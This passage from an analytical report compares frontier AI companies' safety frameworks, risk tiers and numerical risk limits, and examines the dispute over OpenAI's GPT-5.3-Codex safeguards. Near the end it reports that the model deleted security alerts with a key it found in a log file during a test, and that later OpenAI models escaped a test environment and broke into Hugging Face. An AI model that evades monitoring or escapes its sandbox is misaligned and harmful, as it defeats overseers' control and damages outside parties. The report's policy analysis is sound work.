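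Anthropic's 2025 limit of 2.8× uplift may have come from reasoning like this, but without the calculation, readers can't tell how many attempts the company assumed or how much risk it was willing to accept.

Other industries already use numerical risk limits, according to Koessler and colleagues. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. US nuclear regulators use risk limits indirectly, to help decide which safety measures plants need.

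The comparison with AI is limited, because engineers can test an aircraft part for thousands of hours and don't face an attacker looking for ways around their precautions. Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable. They recommend that, for now, developers base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk limits to help set those thresholds. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to decide how much risk society should accept.

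In 2024 they observed that companies mostly asked whether a model's abilities could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. They warned that this could make thresholds too restrictive, because other obstacles may prevent the harm. Thresholds can also be too lenient, as with Model B, if many people attempt an attack and the safeguards often fail.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could define using either model capabilities or estimates of risk. The frameworks that followed rely mostly on capabilities. Even the term "risk threshold" does not always refer to a probability, since OpenAI used it in 2023 for thresholds that Koessler and colleagues classify as capability thresholds.

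### The case for keeping tiers

The main obstacle to estimating a probability is the lack of base rates, meaning records of how often an event normally happens. If a certain kind of attack hasn't occurred in 50 years, its yearly probability could be anywhere from one in a million to about 6%, since even at 6% there would be roughly a 5% chance of 50 years without an attack. The record is even less informative if AI is changing what attackers can do. xAI has said much the same about loss of control.

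But a developer that releases a model has to make some judgment about those probabilities. If it can't tell whether the yearly chance is 0.001% or 1%, it can publish that range. Unlike the label "low", the range would show readers how little the developer knows.

NVIDIA doubts that an exact number would help. A figure such as "0.37%" can look like a measurement when it is someone's guess. Ranges reduce this problem, but a reader may remember only the middle of the range or its most frightening end. Murray and colleagues handle it better by publishing their inputs, so readers can see which came from data and which from judgment.

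Timing is a better reason to use tiers. A developer can test a model's abilities before anyone outside the company uses it, while evidence about real attacks arrives after people have been harmed. If a model becomes able to guide novices through making a pathogen, the developer should add safeguards without waiting for a good estimate of how many novices will try. This is a strong argument for letting a tier trigger safeguards, but it isn't a reason against also publishing an estimate of the remaining risk.

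Publishing a full calculation for a biological attack might also aid attackers by revealing which step is hardest, how much the model helps with it and how often the safeguards fail. A developer could instead publish the total and give the inputs only to a regulator. Outsiders would have to trust the regulator to check the inputs, but they would still learn more than they do from a tier alone.

Koessler and colleagues also worry that a firm limit on risk would encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. This would be easy because so many of the inputs are uncertain. A company that halved its estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success without the model, the added uplift and the share that gets past safeguards would lower the result by a factor of 16, and each change might look reasonable by itself. Outside review would help, especially if the reviewers could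 see the inputs. Tiers are vulnerable to similar pressure, since a company can choose an easier baseline or dismiss an unwelcome test result.

### The case for publishing numbers

Every release implies a risk tolerance, whether or not the developer writes it down. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system even though this raises the chance of someone obtaining a biological weapon by 0.01%. Another company might accept an increase of 1%, and both could call the remaining risk acceptable. Setting a limit in advance would reveal this difference and make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is low enough.

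A written limit can be useful even if nobody can tell whether a particular model meets it, because the public could still object to a limit of 1% a year. But that uncertainty is a good reason not to base a release decision on the number alone.

Numerical probabilities also let readers check a developer's judgment. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. If a company gave 20 events a 10% chance each and nine of them happened, readers would have reason to distrust its next estimate. They can't test a rating of "low" this way, because almost any outcome is compatible with it.

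Catastrophes are too rare for this test, since a company that estimated a 0.1% chance each year might need many centuries of evidence to check its estimate. But developers could forecast related events that happen more often, such as the chance that outsiders find a universal jailbreak within three months, or the number of accounts the developer will ban for seeking help with weapons. Accurate forecasts wouldn't prove that the catastrophe estimate was right, though repeated failure would be a reason to doubt it.

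Tiers also don't help readers work out the total risk from several models. Suppose ten developers each release a model and rate its risk "low". If "low" means an independent 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is almost 10%. If it means 0.001%, the combined chance is about 0.01%. A government might respond very differently to these two levels of risk, but the ten ratings would be the same.

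Adding the numbers can also mislead. If the same attacker could use any of the ten models, the risks overlap and the sum is too high. One model might also help plan an attack and another help carry it out, creating a risk that neither developer had counted. Analysts could try to correct for both problems if the developers published their assumptions about attackers.

A common unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, would also help a single company compare different dangers. Koessler and colleagues point out that capability thresholds for different dangers may correspond to very different levels of risk, so a company could spend heavily on a small danger and neglect a larger one. They acknowledge that a company could make these comparisons with risk estimates alone, without committing to a limit.

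## Comparing risk levels between developers

Suppose OpenAI and Meta each rate a new model "High". A reader can treat the two models as similarly dangerous only if the companies use the word in similar ways. Reviewers who compared the frameworks found that most share an outline, but they found much less agreement on the details needed to compare the size of a risk.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

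*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scores twelve companies on 65 criteria. The criteria are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are weighted by importance. Scores range from 0% for a topic the company never mentions to 100% for an exemplary commitment.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
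|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

The last column matters most here because it covers how a company decides how much risk is too much. One criterion measures whether the company describes, at least in words, the most risk it will accept. Meta scored 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms.

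Another criterion is whether a company sets a risk tolerance that combines probability with severity. No company scored above 10%. OpenAI and Magic got 10% for putting rough figures on severe harm, although neither gave a probability. Meta got 10% for saying it hoped its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks. Scores on the other criteria were also low, so the highest overall score for setting a risk tolerance among the twelve companies was Meta's 22%.

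The researchers also looked for probability or severity scores attached to risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm could happen, but found none. Cohere rated the likelihood of some harms and NVIDIA had a scoring formula, but neither company connected its ratings to a scenario. xAI came closest to publishing a full risk model, listing five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon. It did not estimate the chance of success at each step, though an outsider could try to, as Murray and colleagues did for ransomware.

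SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. It would score 54% overall, 75% on governance and 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. A company could therefore improve a good deal by copying its rivals, especially on governance, but it would still lack a risk tolerance with a probability in it, because none of the twelve had written one.

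### How much weight the scores can bear

SaferAI scored what companies promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. Its researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its evaluation results. Conversely, a company whose staff manage risk carefully could score badly because its written framework is short. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would not reach it.

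Judgment affects the scores too. SaferAI found that no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, and gave "refusal rate >99%" as an example of one. Yet xAI's August 2025 framework required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, which appears to be such a standard. SaferAI may have counted it under a different criterion. It publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check. Small differences in the totals, such as the one point between Meta and Google, mean little because the scale for a single criterion moves in steps of 10 to 25 points.

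G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third. SaferAI has a conflict of interest because it helped write G42's framework, though G42's rank comes mostly from its governance score. G42 scored 18% on risk analysis and evaluation, about the same as the median.

The ranking's biggest limitation is that it may be out of date. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic released version 3.0 after they had finished. Google, Meta and xAI have also replaced their frameworks, and OpenAI has added a second one. The finding about probability still holds for these four companies, whose 2026 frameworks don't state a numerical probability of catastrophe that the company would accept. For Anthropic, the researchers scored the Responsible Scaling Policy instead of the Frontier Compliance Framework, which was written for SB 53, because they considered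 the scaling policy more comprehensive.

The twelve companies are also only part of the industry. Six others, including Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had promised to publish a framework but hadn't done so when SaferAI made its assessment. DeepSeek and Alibaba hadn't promised to publish one.

### Where reviewers disagree

Reviews rank the same companies differently, mainly because they assess different things. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a website that grades companies' safety practices, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute's index also placed Google higher. AI Lab Watch and the Institute also consider evidence such as safety research and model cards, while SaferAI considered only the companies' frameworks. SaferAI's comparison is therefore more useful for learning what Meta has committed to, and the other two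 are more useful for judging how seriously Meta takes safety.

The Future of Life Institute gave xAI half marks for numerical risk tolerance in July 2025, while SaferAI gave it no credit on its criterion for combining probability with severity. The two probably differ on how to score an incomplete answer. xAI had named a severity, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and SaferAI credited this under its criterion for tolerances stated in words.

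METR doesn't score frameworks but records which elements each contains. Its December 2025 comparison makes the industry look more uniform than SaferAI's does:

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
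| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| A commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

All twelve companies have some form of accountability by METR's count, but the median company scored 20% for governance in SaferAI's study. Both results can be right because METR counts even a single sentence about oversight, while SaferAI gives it few points.

The two reviews differ more directly on xAI. METR doesn't list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development. SaferAI gave xAI's policy for putting development on hold 50%, tied for the highest score. But it noted that xAI had hedged heavily by writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Readers could disagree about whether that is a commitment, depending on how much weight they give to "may". Anthropic and Meta, which also scored 50%, have since weakened their commitments to stop.

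### Five frameworks side by side

The table below covers the 2026 documents of the five developers that SaferAI treats as the frontier leaders. For Anthropic, it uses the voluntary policy because the public descriptions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework don't give the framework's tiers.

| Document | Number of tiers | Basis of the tiers | Statement of likelihood | Risk tolerance | Date estimate for the next tier |
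|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May | Three for each of three risks; none for manipulation | Capability | OpenAI says it estimates probability, but publishes no figures or defined terms | "Acceptable levels", undefined | None in the public text |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July | Separate thresholds, no common scale | Capability; for misalignment, also how people use the system | Individuals and small teams should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe | No figure | If published, should be in the compliance framework |
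| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April | One to three thresholds, depending on the risk | Capability mixed with expected harm | Refers to an "increase in likelihood of harm" | An acceptable increase, size not given | None in the public text |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 7 April | Three | Contribution to a threat scenario; for the top level, sometimes also whether safeguards work | No probability for any of its eight outcomes | For deployment, the risk of a "moderate or lower" model | Meta has not signed the Code, which requires one |
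| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, 30 June | Mentioned, not defined | Not defined | xAI promises an estimate, but publishes none | Not defined | None in the public text |

Risk labels are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and "critical" is the least reliable of them. If a model made it much easier for an unskilled person to produce and release a known pathogen, OpenAI would rate it High, its second-highest rating, but it would be Critical under the Microsoft framework that METR quotes. Google calls all its main thresholds critical, including the one for CBRN weapons, which also concerns attackers with modest means. At Meta, a model can become Critical partly because the company can't find safeguards that work. A model that one company rates "critical" could therefore be less dangerous than one that another company rates "high".

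The tolerance column is more uniform, but only because every company leaves out the number.

### Lining up biological weapons

Biological weapons should be the easiest risk to compare, because it is among the most common risks in the frameworks and the companies describe it in similar language. These are the lower thresholds of three developers, as METR quoted them in December 2025:

| | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 |
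|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | People with low to medium resources |
| What it helps them do | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Create or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it | Carry out attacks in Google's reference scenarios |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | None in the definition | A world without generative AI |
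| How much help | "Meaningful" assistance | The model can "significantly help" | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI and Anthropic describe nearly the same attacker, but OpenAI's definition is met once that person can create the threat, while Anthropic's also required help with deploying it. Google describes the attacker's resources instead of their skill. Its definition may therefore cover a retired virologist with a small home laboratory, who has few resources but is not a novice, and exclude a billionaire whose only training is an undergraduate biology degree. OpenAI's definition covers the billionaire, who is a novice.

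OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could test the same model and reach three different verdicts without any of them making a mistake. In a hypothetical test, biology students using the model succeed at making a harmless stand-in for a known pathogen three times as often as they would with the tools of 2021, but the model gives them no useful help with releasing a pathogen. OpenAI would probably rate the model High. Anthropic could have concluded that it fell short of CBRN-3. Google would have to judge how much expected harm the model adds, and it doesn't publish how it does this.

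The thresholds have since diverged further. OpenAI carried its definition over into Tier 2 of its new framework, and Google's has changed little. For known weapons, Anthropic's threshold now depends on whether individuals and small teams become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That depends partly on conditions outside the model, so the result can't be translated into a level on OpenAI's scale.

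For new kinds of weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on severity. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Critical level concerns agents that could cause "millions of deaths". Anthropic's threshold concerns damage comparable to or worse than COVID-19's, which also killed millions. But OpenAI considers what an expert could do with the model, while Anthropic considers a well-funded team and whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist. OpenAI's level also includes a model that makes a biological threat without human help, which Anthropic's threshold does not. Google has no higher CBRN level to compare.

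#### Shared tests

If two developers use the same test, their models' scores can be compared even when the developers define risk levels differently. The system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex both give an expert score of 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images, so the companies probably used the same set. Both companies reported that their models scored higher than the experts.

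Even then, a reader has to check whether the other company counts refusals as correct answers, as OpenAI does. On this test, the models in OpenAI's comparison refused less than 4% of the time. On a different biology test in the same card, one older model refused or gave only a cautious partial answer 30% of the time, often enough that the way refusals are scored could reverse a ranking.

The meaning of "expert level" also varies, even within one document. For the virology questions, OpenAI uses the median expert as the baseline. For a test on published laboratory procedures, it gives both the median expert's score (42%) and the experts' consensus score (54%). For a test on unpublished procedures, it uses the expert at the 80th percentile. A statement that a model "exceeds experts" could refer to any of these baselines.

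### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Loose wording makes it hard to compare companies and to tell whether a company has kept its own promises. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, raised this problem days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The group alleged that OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

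The argument depends on a table in the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI lists four safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity. One is to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI does not mention in that entry how independently the model can work.

In the neighboring column, which describes the risk that the safeguards address, OpenAI writes that a model could get past sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. OpenAI says this condition also applies to the safeguard. It told Nolan that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, and that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

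OpenAI's reading explains why the safeguard exists, since a model that can't act alone for long has less opportunity to undermine its monitors. But the plain wording favors the Midas Project, because OpenAI put the autonomy condition in its explanation of the risk and left it out of the requirement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

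A second table in the framework adds to the confusion. It lists long-range autonomy as a research area, with a "potential response" of requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model is High in any tracked category. This requirement could apply to every High model, or only to High models that also have long-range autonomy. The word "potential" also makes it unclear whether OpenAI had committed to the response.

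#### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading, the outcome depends on whether the model could complete tasks independently, which the company could not measure well. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that these couldn't prove the model lacked this ability, and that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for it.

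The GPT-5.3-Codex card has evidence both for and against long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model set off too many alarms to finish its task, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then completed the attack. After OpenAI closed that route, the model kept trying similar ones without success. But it failed the hardest exercises in evading defenses and solved none of the multi-stage scenarios from Irregular, an outside laboratory. The framework's threshold for long-range autonomy requires a model to be able to carry out an entire severe attack, including deceiving people when necessary. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that the model fell short.

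OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. It also lacked a definitive test for long-range autonomy, but there it dropped a safeguard because the model had not clearly demonstrated the ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would probably have had to put the safeguards in place for large-scale internal use.

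#### Official responses and later events

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but SaferAI's researchers consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

The allegation came up again in July, after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behavior doesn't show that OpenAI misjudged that model in February, but it does mean OpenAI can't use its February defense for the newer ones.

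Several experts told Nolan that the models also appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Johnston agreed, but noted that one route to Critical requires zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", another loose phrase that left it unclear whether the exploits used against Hugging Face qualified. The other route, which requires a new strategy for attacking a hardened target given only a high-level goal, doesn't depend on that phrase. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether it considered the models Critical.

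California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In the November lawsuit, the state asks a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, and Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive, the Associated Press reported. Neither the department's statement nor the Associated Press report mentions GPT-5.3-Codex, so they don't show who was right in February.

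OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence like this invented one: "These safeguards apply before more than 100 employees use a model rated High in cybersecurity, unless an outside evaluator has found that the model cannot work alone for more than a day." An outsider might think the limit of 100 employees or one day is too high, but could check whether OpenAI had kept the promise.

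The law may encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks, since these are harder to violate. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company now designates for SB 53, doesn't tie particular safeguards to particular tiers in its public text, so a watchdog would struggle to make the February allegation under it. There is no evidence that OpenAI wrote the framework this way to avoid such disputes.

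### Whether the frameworks are converging

Developers have learned from one another. In notes to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track, and says its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. The Code has also made frameworks more alike by naming four risks that every signatory must assess and requiring tiers for them. Readers can now expect an unfamiliar framework to have sections on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

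This common outline makes omissions visible, such as the missing table for manipulation in OpenAI's framework. It also lets the AI Office ask every company the same question and compare the answers, including confidential ones. Some of the remaining differences are reasonable, since a company that sells to businesses faces different misuse from one with a public chatbot.

But a shared outline can hide a loss of detail. SaferAI tracked what happened when Google DeepMind moved from version 2.0 of its framework to version 3.0 in 2025:

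| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Cyberattacks | Two thresholds with quantitative benchmarks | One threshold with a shared definition |
| Who reviews the risk | Named three internal councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

The cyber threshold in version 3.0 of Google's framework is more like Google's thresholds for other risks, but less useful to readers. xAI's framework changed similarly in June 2026, following the Code's structure more closely but losing its two numerical limits. Neither case shows that the Code caused the loss, and Google may have found its older thresholds poorly designed. SaferAI's researchers warn that when a company doesn't explain its changes, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something or weakened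 its policy. They contrast such unexplained changes with version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally but came with a long public explanation.

The versions of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's frameworks that SaferAI read also allowed each company to consider competitors' models or safeguards when judging its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. This is a real difficulty for the company, but if it judges itself against competitors, its standard for "acceptable" risk may change as they do. If every company's safeguards became a little worse each year, each could keep reporting that it was no riskier than the others.

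The frameworks have converged on which dangers to discuss and, more loosely, on how to arrange them in tiers, but not on a unit for measuring risk. For biological weapons, developers could make a modest start by agreeing on one kind of user, one task and one baseline year, and by publishing the results of the same trial for every new model. They could still disagree about how much uplift is too much, but readers could see how large the disagreement was.
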